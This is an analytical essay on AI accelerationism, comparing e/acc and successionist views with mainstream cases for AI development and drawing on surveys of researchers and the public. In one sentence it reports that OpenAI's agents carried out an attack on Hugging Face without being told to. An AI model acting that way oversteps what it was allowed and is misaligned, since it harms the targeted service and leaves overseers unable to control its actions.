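People on the left who want to restrain AI companies can be equally harsh. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult", much as Trump's allies do, and fears that the sale of Anthropic's shares will bring the movement billions of dollars. The New Republic complains that the movement gives the very rich a moral excuse for getting richer. The accusations of conspiracy are hard to reconcile, since some critics say the movement is strangling the AI industry and others say it is serving it.

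The campaign against the doomers gained nothing obvious from the midterm elections in November. The Center for AI Safety, an interested party, reports in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that a political committee favouring AI rules won all six races in which it spent money. In 44 of the 45 local votes on data centres with complete results, voters either backed new restrictions or rejected new projects. But the Center admits that most campaigns against data centres were about noise, electricity bills and the environment, and some people in the industry said voters were simply judging Trump.

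## Who holds these views, and what the rhetoric does to opinion

The November elections are poor evidence of how many people think superintelligence is humanity's destiny. Interviews and surveys are better evidence, although pollsters have rarely asked about that belief directly.

### Who joined effective accelerationism

Nadia Asparouhova wrote the fullest sympathetic account of the movement for The New Atlantis in early 2024. In her telling, it began with frustrated engineers early in the Covid pandemic, when Guillaume Verdon and a handful of other Twitter users held late-night voice chats about where the world was going. Many of them worked for big technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble with their employers. Verdon later said that bureaucracy had crushed talented engineers, and that he had wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". He left his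 job, moved back in with his parents, and took out a personal loan to start a company.

Asparouhova argues that e/acc appealed to people in the technology industry because it offered them a way to feel proud again. Outsiders had admired technology companies until the mid-2010s, then began to blame them for high rents, political division and the election of Donald Trump, and many people in the industry felt ashamed. The appeal to pride helps to explain why many of the people e/acc attracted did not work on AI. One anonymous poster urged people to "just build", whether that meant a family, a start-up or a spaceship, and most of them could do so by carrying on with what they were already doing.

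Mother Jones, which is hostile to the movement, similarly says that people like e/acc because it prescribes no actions or measure of a better world. An admirer and an opponent are unlikely to share a bias, so the explanation is probably right about at least some followers. But both accounts rely largely on what the founders and other prominent users said in public, and ordinary followers may have had other reasons.

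It is hard to tell how much of this is a joke. Verdon admitted that his first announcement, in May 2022, was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative post. Asparouhova found the founders more moderate than their memes when they were being serious, and both said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. A person can post about the will of the universe for fun and disown the post if someone objects. Nobody seems to have measured how many people with "e/acc" in their display names accept the cosmology.

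The word "decel" had a social meaning before it had much to do with policy. According to Asparouhova, the typical decel was a comfortable employee of a big technology company who cared more about promotion than about making history. Early accelerationists who used the word were therefore often insulting their own colleagues.

In an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites, effective accelerationists split roughly evenly between left and right. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* quotes the historian Fred Turner's explanation that accelerationists in Silicon Valley think they can get rid of left and right "if we just get technology right". The poll covered only people who happened to see it and chose to answer, and it is out of date, since Marc Andreessen, the movement's best-known ally, went on to support Trump in 2024.

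### Inside the laboratories

People who build the most powerful models often talk about superintelligence, but they aren't necessarily accelerationists. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with researchers at universities and leading AI companies. All the company researchers interviewed had thought seriously about AI that improves its successors and reported discussing it regularly at work. Several academics had given it little thought. One participant said an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

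Some of the people who expect superintelligence soon are among the most frightened in the industry, although company researchers might seem to be believers in destiny. One of these researchers praised his company's leaders for speaking openly about their worries. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

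Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It recruited people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews show that such people work in the laboratories, but not how common they are.

No good survey of technology workers appears to have asked separately about destiny, duty and the motives of critics. The nearest thing to a count is the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which 1,300 employees signed in July. But a petition counts only its supporters, and the employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, or never seen it.

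### What AI researchers want

In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. It published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

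Despite that gap, the experts were about as likely as the public to worry more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much (56 per cent of experts and 58 per cent of the public). At least 12 per cent of the experts must therefore have been both optimistic about AI and worried about weak regulation, and the true overlap is probably larger.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives results from a larger survey, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent of the researchers said a faster pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5 to 9 per cent since the previous year's survey.

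The median researcher in that survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The average was 18 per cent because some people gave very high figures. Portfolio reports that in a separate survey, only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes that survey as covering 4,260 researchers. The two findings are compatible, since someone can think a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe is serious and still spend more time worrying about other problems, such as deepfakes.

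AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers, and only about 10 per cent replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the previous round may have been biased towards alarm. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true share who want a slower pace is below 34 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and attributes some of the criticism to an earlier description that was too brief. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but worried people may still have replied more often within each group. The sample also probably has too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, and nobody knows which way that would move the results.

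All of those answers came before the events of 2026. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) puts the figure at more than half, but that includes those who would stop development altogether, and it may come from the same survey. With so few people, even a random sample could be wrong by nine or ten percentage points, so a rise from 34 to 40 per cent could be chance. Cybernews also asked a different question.

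Hope and caution again go together in the Cybernews results. Of the researchers, 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

### The question about succession

None of these figures shows how many researchers would welcome AI as humanity's successor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers estimated the likelihood of outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad for humans, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. A successionist could agree that extinction would be bad for humans and still think it good for the universe.

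Researchers also estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Richard Sutton, who expects AI to take power and thinks we should not resist, might give a high number, and so might Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to prevent it. An average of their answers would not show that they disagree about whether to prevent this outcome.

To tell them apart, a pollster could ask, "If conscious AIs replaced humanity and lived better lives than ours, would that be good or bad?" It would help to ask next about a version in which people die out voluntarily and another in which they don't. No one appears to have published a large survey of researchers with questions like these. Dan Faggella remarked that most people in the room at his New York symposium favoured succession, but this can't replace a survey because he had invited them to discuss that subject.

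### What the public wants

In four polls of Americans, 63 or 64 per cent opposed or feared rapid AI progress, which makes the results look like the same finding. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, paid for the earliest poll, which Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published the second in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The firm Public First conducted the third for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes it. The last comes from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports its results.

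| Sponsor | Date | Sample | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | September 2023 | 1,118 | 63% said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence |
| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025 | 2,000 | 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
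| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | 64% said AI is developing too quickly in the United States |

The Future of Life Institute's figure combines people who think superhuman AI should wait until it is safe with people who think it should never be built. Many people at AI companies would also take the first position, at least in public, but far fewer would take the second. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation, but that option would also have put off anyone who wanted fast development with some regulation.

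Politico's 63 per cent includes 26 per cent who called the risk moderate, and only 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. When asked whether to pause development because of the risks, 48 per cent said yes and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Many more people therefore see at least a moderate risk than want a pause.

Agree-or-disagree survey statements are even less reliable. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey 47.9 per cent of Americans agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". In the same survey, 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5 per cent agreed with both. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, though a few of those who agreed with both may have been imagining a person using AI to kill everyone.

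AP-NORC has no evident interest in the result, and it drew its respondents from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Its question about pace is also the simplest. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said it was too fast. So did 54 per cent of Republicans, even though Trump opposed a slowdown.

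CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a mid-September YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults. Most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Some respondents may not have noticed the tension between these goals. The goals are compatible if China slows down too, or if America's lead is large enough to give some of it up, which is roughly Dario Amodei's position.

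How much people care about competing with China depends on what other priorities a poll asks about, so advocates on either side can quote accurate figures. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute tested five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China does, and a majority rejected each one.

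### How many people could hold the full view

The 8 per cent of Americans who say AI is developing too slowly are a rough upper limit on public support for the claim that we have a duty to hasten superintelligence. Someone who believes that claim is unlikely to call the pace too fast, although a few accelerationists may be satisfied with the pace of 2026. Most of the 8 per cent probably have ordinary reasons for wanting faster progress, such as a sick relative who needs a treatment. Among AI researchers, the equivalent limit was about a third at the end of 2024, but some of them may want faster progress because their own projects are going slowly.

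The destiny claim may be far more common, because people can believe it without liking it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, holds something close to this belief but has no wish to help bring it about. He told the AP that he expects self-driving trucks to replace him. "It's going to evolve," he said, adding that he could do nothing to control it.

These limits suggest that enthusiasts for the whole ideology are a small minority, but the movement's influence does not depend on winning over the public. Asparouhova lists Andreessen among those it had interested by 2024, along with Garry Tan, who runs the start-up funder Y Combinator, and Jim O'Neill, an investor who later became Trump's deputy health secretary. An investor with a few billion dollars can decide which companies get funding, whether or not the public thinks AI is moving too fast. Government policy does not necessarily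 follow public opinion either. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

### What the rhetoric does to opinion

Polls can't show whether arguments about AI change minds, because people choose what they read. The best experimental evidence on warnings comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more.

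This counts against the simplest form of the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction. But people answering a questionnaire can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the finding does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

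In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Each person read a nationalist message about competition with China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no extra message. The messages mostly made little difference to what people wanted, but the warning about an arms race made people less willing to invest more in military AI. The nationalist message had no clear effect. The experiment was about weapons and took place four years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how the same message would affect support for a law on AI today.

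Experts may react differently from the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that more than three quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a small experiment within the survey, each expert read either a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news story about AI for comparison. None of these passages made the accelerationists' case, so the experiment could not show whether that case persuades anyone.

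No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people that superintelligence is inevitable makes them less willing to regulate it. Researchers could easily test this by giving one group a passage saying that nobody can stop superintelligence and another a passage of the same length about how AI works, then asking both groups whether they support the same bill. If about half of people supported the bill to begin with, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points.

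The effect of this rhetoric on support for regulation is hard to guess. People may give up on a law they think can't work, or they may demand one more urgently. In March 2023 the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders that they were "freaking people out" and that their style was making people at non-profits panic and agitate for regulation. If she was right, the rhetoric was encouraging the restraints the founders feared. But she was describing people she knew about, and nobody has tested her claim.

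There also appears to be no experiment on whether calling someone a "doomer" or "decel" lowers trust in what they say. Research on other labels is mixed. Michael Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016) reports two experiments, with 150 and 802 participants, in which calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" did not make people believe it less. But in *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that people saw typical feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric, and were less willing to adopt behaviour that such activists recommended. "Doomer" describes a person rather than a claim, so the research on activists may be the better guide. The word's effect would still depend on whether listeners already have a stereotype of a doomer, and many of the people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may never have heard the word.

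## How the mainstream case for AI development differs

Many people want AI to advance quickly because they hope for better medicine or higher incomes, or because they fear falling behind China. Supporters of this mainstream case think people should develop AI to benefit humans, and that evidence, trade-offs and public control should shape how they do it. Some expect AI to transform the world within ten years and others expect it to take several decades, so a dramatic forecast does not make someone an accelerationist.

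### Health, science and income

Amodei makes the most ambitious version of the case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He guesses that it could do in five to ten years what human biologists would have done in fifty to a hundred. He thinks this might end most cancers, cure most mental illness and extend lifespans to 150 years.

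Amodei reaches this figure by asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that cleverer researchers would make such discoveries sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Other steps can't go much faster, because growing cells and running trials on patients take time. If nine tenths of a project is thinking and one tenth is waiting for cells to grow, the project would go only ten times as fast even if AI did all the thinking instantly.

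CRISPR is a good example for Amodei, but he chose it in hindsight, and some other discoveries may not have come any sooner, however intelligent the researchers were. He calls his figures guesses.

He is less confident about incomes. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so reaching China's level of roughly $13,000 would take slightly more than ten years.

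Economists disagree enormously about growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compare forecasts that range from a few per cent of extra output over a decade to an explosion. A typical low estimate multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the money it saves there. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put these at about 4.6 per cent and 14.4 per cent over ten years, which gives

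0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a rise in productivity of about two thirds of one per cent. The high estimates assume that AI can do research. Its ideas then raise output, some of the output pays for more AI researchers, and they have more ideas. Human researchers can't multiply that way.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the gap between low and high growth forecasts to whether the forecaster expects artificial general intelligence, and note that the low forecasts consider only models of GPT-4's generation. The low forecasts are therefore out of date, though this doesn't make the high ones right. O'Neill and colleagues want rich countries to stop pursuing growth, and fear that explosive growth would be catastrophic for the environment. People who welcome growth also have to ask how much risk it justifies, and in Charles Jones's model, those who are already rich should accept very little.

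### A technology like electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may matter as much as electricity but will spread about as slowly. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but it takes longer for companies to build products with it and for workers to change how they do their jobs. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

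Safety concerns slow things further in fields such as medicine. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent, and think that people can keep control of AI without drastic new policies. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a difficulty for this last view, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that security failed, and that companies know how to improve security. The attack has little bearing on their argument that AI will change the economy slowly.

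They recommend *resilience*, or preparing society to withstand harm from any source, for example by paying experts to find flaws in hospital software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose most *nonproliferation*, or limiting who may have powerful AI, because it concentrates power and fails completely if one barrier breaks. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it comes before any clear harm, falls on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

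Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days between models meets these standards fairly well. It is precautionary, but it would restrict the company whose own model might get out of control, and it would go through Congress.

### National security

Amodei expects AI to improve health almost everywhere, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict. In 2024 he therefore proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure their supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use their lead to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to countries that joined them. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up their means of attack.

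The security argument doesn't depend on a theory of the universe, or even on AI being good for the world. Someone who wished that nobody had invented AI could still want a democracy to have the best version. But the argument supports speed less than it seems to, because America can widen its lead either by building faster or by making China build more slowly, and can then use some of that lead time for safety work. Amodei could therefore call for rapid building in 2024 and a slower pace in 2026 without giving up the security argument.

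Whether this works depends partly on export controls. Kapoor and Narayanan call controls on chips a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about. They doubt that the controls can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because the models anyone can use are only months behind the best ones. If they are right, America's lead is small, and both caution and speed would help it less than their advocates hope.

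### Between the camps

Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but is more selective. Buterin set it out in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) summarised the idea as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technology, but to favour what helps them defend themselves over what helps them do harm. He worries most about superintelligent AI, which he thinks could bring doom or permanently disempower humanity if people build it wrongly.

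A vaccine is clearly defensive, but a program that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because a bank can use it to repair its systems and a thief can use it to break into them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders have made better use of such programs so far, partly because they have fuller access to the systems they test.

Buterin's emphasis on decentralisation also sets him against people on both sides. According to Unchained, he complains of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". Examples would include a world government banning AI or a single company building superintelligence first. The physicist Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that no single slogan, such as "stop" or "go faster", captures Buterin's position.

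The main difficulty for d/acc is that defences have often come after the damage. People had been harming the ozone layer for years before they agreed to protect it, and acting late still worked because the harm was slow and reversible. If a superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity, as Buterin fears, a defence built afterwards would be too late. He would have to show that defensive technology can be ready in advance, or accept some limits on dangerous technology.

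Developers who ask to slow down are also hard to place in either camp. Amodei still wants to build powerful AI and Altman still wants superintelligence, but both now say that the pace should depend on safety. In his reply to Andreessen, Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, called himself a techno-optimist too, and said that optimists should work on the risks rather than "casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy".

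### Six differences

The table compares the mainstream case with the full ideology, in which superintelligence is destined, people must hasten it, and critics are enemies.

| Question | The ideology | The mainstream case |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a future good? | More intelligence or captured energy, in any form | Better human lives |
| Is the outcome chosen or fated? | The universe or history is heading there | It depends largely on what people do |
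| Could evidence change the recommendation? | No, since faster is always better | Yes, it could favour going faster, slower or in another direction |
| What is risk? | An excuse for delay, or a price worth paying | A reason to take precautions, to weigh against benefits |
| Who may decide? | Markets, builders or the most intelligent | The public, through laws and institutions as well as markets |
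| Why do people disagree? | They are afraid, corrupt or hostile | They have different evidence, forecasts or values |

Few people take the same side on every question. Andreessen agrees with the mainstream that AI should serve humans and that the future is open, but he agrees with the ideologues about risk and about why people disagree.

In their founding notes, Verdon and bayeslord aim to follow the "will of the universe", while Amodei looks for ways to "directly improve the quality of human life". In practice, people pursuing either goal may do the same research for decades. But if intelligence could spread faster by leaving humans behind, Verdon and bayeslord would have a reason to go ahead and Amodei would have a reason to refuse.

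Verdon says that climbing the Kardashev scale "is our destiny", whereas Amodei writes of his hopes for poor countries that "success is not guaranteed and depends on our collective efforts". On Amodei's view, people have to think about how to get vaccines to villages and how to deal with corrupt officials, and he discusses both.

The notes describe e/acc as "having faith" in a process of adaptation, while Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to "improve their readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes". Anyone can claim to have an open mind, so people's records are a better test than their promises. In 2023 Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense, but in 2026 he asked for one. Verdon has changed his measure of progress and his view of human beings since 2022, but he still recommends acceleration.

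Andreessen says that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will", so on his view there is nothing to do about extinction. Amodei says that "the risks are not predetermined", so people can make them larger or smaller, and he has a reason to spend money on preventing extinction. People can also take risk seriously without believing that it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the usual stories about superintelligence but still recommend early warning systems, whistleblower protections and mandatory accident reporting.

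On who should decide, Verdon has defended the influence of billionaires as "proof-of-stake voting". Amodei, who runs an AI company, calls it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". His warning applies to him too unless laws or outside inspectors constrain his company. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about governments. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That standard is hard to meet, and a company could use it to resist rules that most voters want.

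Verdon calls some of his opponents "parasites", whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want readers to understand why people "might sincerely have dramatically differing opinions". Amodei is less generous when he discusses what he calls the opt-out problem. He compares people who might refuse AI's benefits to Luddites and opponents of vaccines, and fears that those "least able to make good decisions" will refuse. He attributes their disagreement to ignorance and doesn't consider that some of them may have good reasons. But he thinks it would be wrong to force them, and he doesn't accuse any of them of wanting to do harm.

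### Two texts by Sam Altman

Some texts, such as Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024), are harder to classify. Altman promises personal teams of AI experts, better health care and eventually "the discovery of all of physics". He plainly values AI for what it can do for people, since he keeps returning to the lives of people around the world.

Altman's essay is less clear about whether the outcome is fated. He describes technology as carrying people from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, a sequence that resembles Ray Kurzweil's epochs. He also calls society "a form of advanced intelligence", which sounds like Nick Land on capitalism, though Altman uses the idea only to explain why people can do more than their grandparents could. But he says "human will" has to pave the way, along with computing power and energy, and he fears people may build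 too little.

Altman is closer to the ideology on whether evidence could change his recommendation. He forecasts that superintelligence may arrive "in a few thousand days", which Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, took to mean sooner than many people expect. Three thousand days would end in December 2032. A Japanese blogger who reposted the essay assumed five thousand, which would end in 2038. Altman adds that it may take longer but that he is confident "we'll get there", so missing any particular date would not prove him wrong. He also calls it a mistake to "get distracted by any particular challenge", because researchers will solve the remaining problems.

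He expects risks as well as benefits, but the only downside he describes in detail is the effect on jobs. He says that building too few data centres and power plants might lead to war, which makes restraint look dangerous. Yet he thinks people have an obligation to find a way through the dangers, which is different from a duty to hurry.

Altman doesn't mention governments, laws or votes in the essay. He wants as many people as possible to have AI, which would spread its benefits, but using a product doesn't give people a say in how fast a company develops the next one. He doesn't attack critics either. The closest he comes is remarking that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, which implies that objectors will change their minds. He says too little about who should decide, or why people disagree, to judge his position on either.

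The statement that Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, is easier to distinguish from these ideologies on several points. Its title puts people first. The company's promise to forgo superintelligence if pursuing it would mean losing human control also implies that the outcome is open, since nobody can promise to forgo something that is fated. OpenAI has evidently changed its conduct in response to evidence too, as its pause that September showed.

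The promise is OpenAI's own, and it remains unclear who would judge when human control was at stake. If OpenAI did, it would be judging a matter in which it has a financial interest worth billions of dollars. A friendly statement also doesn't settle how the company treats dissent, given that it subpoenaed the campaigners at Encode a year earlier.

### The same destiny in milder words?

Some critics think the distinction is too generous to the developers. O'Neill and colleagues argue that accelerationism already influences how companies develop AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the dominant worldview in the debate treats AI as an exception to the history of technology. If a chief executive says that powerful AI is inevitable, it may matter little to the public whether he attributes this to markets or thermodynamics.

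*Machines of Loving Grace* provides some support for this. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything, because market forces drive it. He also argues that simple intuitions about fairness and cooperation lead people towards democracy and the rule of law. He says humanity was already heading there, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and AI can help it get there sooner. Verdon and bayeslord's argument has a similar structure, since they write of a "bias" towards smarter civilisations.

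Amodei has a different destination in mind, a society in which people have rights and children don't die of preventable diseases. He values it for those reasons, not because history is heading there. Earlier in the essay he says that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and he tells readers that they will have to fight for it. This is hard to reconcile with his ending, but it shows what he would do if the trend ran the other way. Someone who judged what is good by history's direction would have to go along with a trend towards dictatorship.

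The critics are right about part of Amodei's view. If powerful AI is inevitable, the public can choose only how it arrives, and people who would rather do without it have no say. Amodei bases his claim that it is inevitable on a forecast about markets, which a law or treaty could prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem because they think even useful technologies spread only as far as people and institutions let them.

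Accelerationists can make nearly the opposite complaint, that respectable developers also believe that growth is good, that no planner can run an economy and that competition will produce ever more powerful AI, but are too polite to admit where this leads. Mainstream developers do share the first two beliefs. Amodei doubts that even a very powerful AI could plan an economy centrally, and thinks people have to manage something so complex in a mostly decentralised way. This is close to step 6 of the argument in the notes.

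But Amodei draws a different conclusion. He points out that governments and international bodies eradicated smallpox through top-down campaigns, and that economic planners helped several East Asian countries grow by about 10 per cent a year through a few policies, such as promoting exports, without trying to control everything. He also says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones. A process that maximised only total growth would do nothing to prevent that result, so accelerationists who admit to wanting such a process are not speaking for Amodei.
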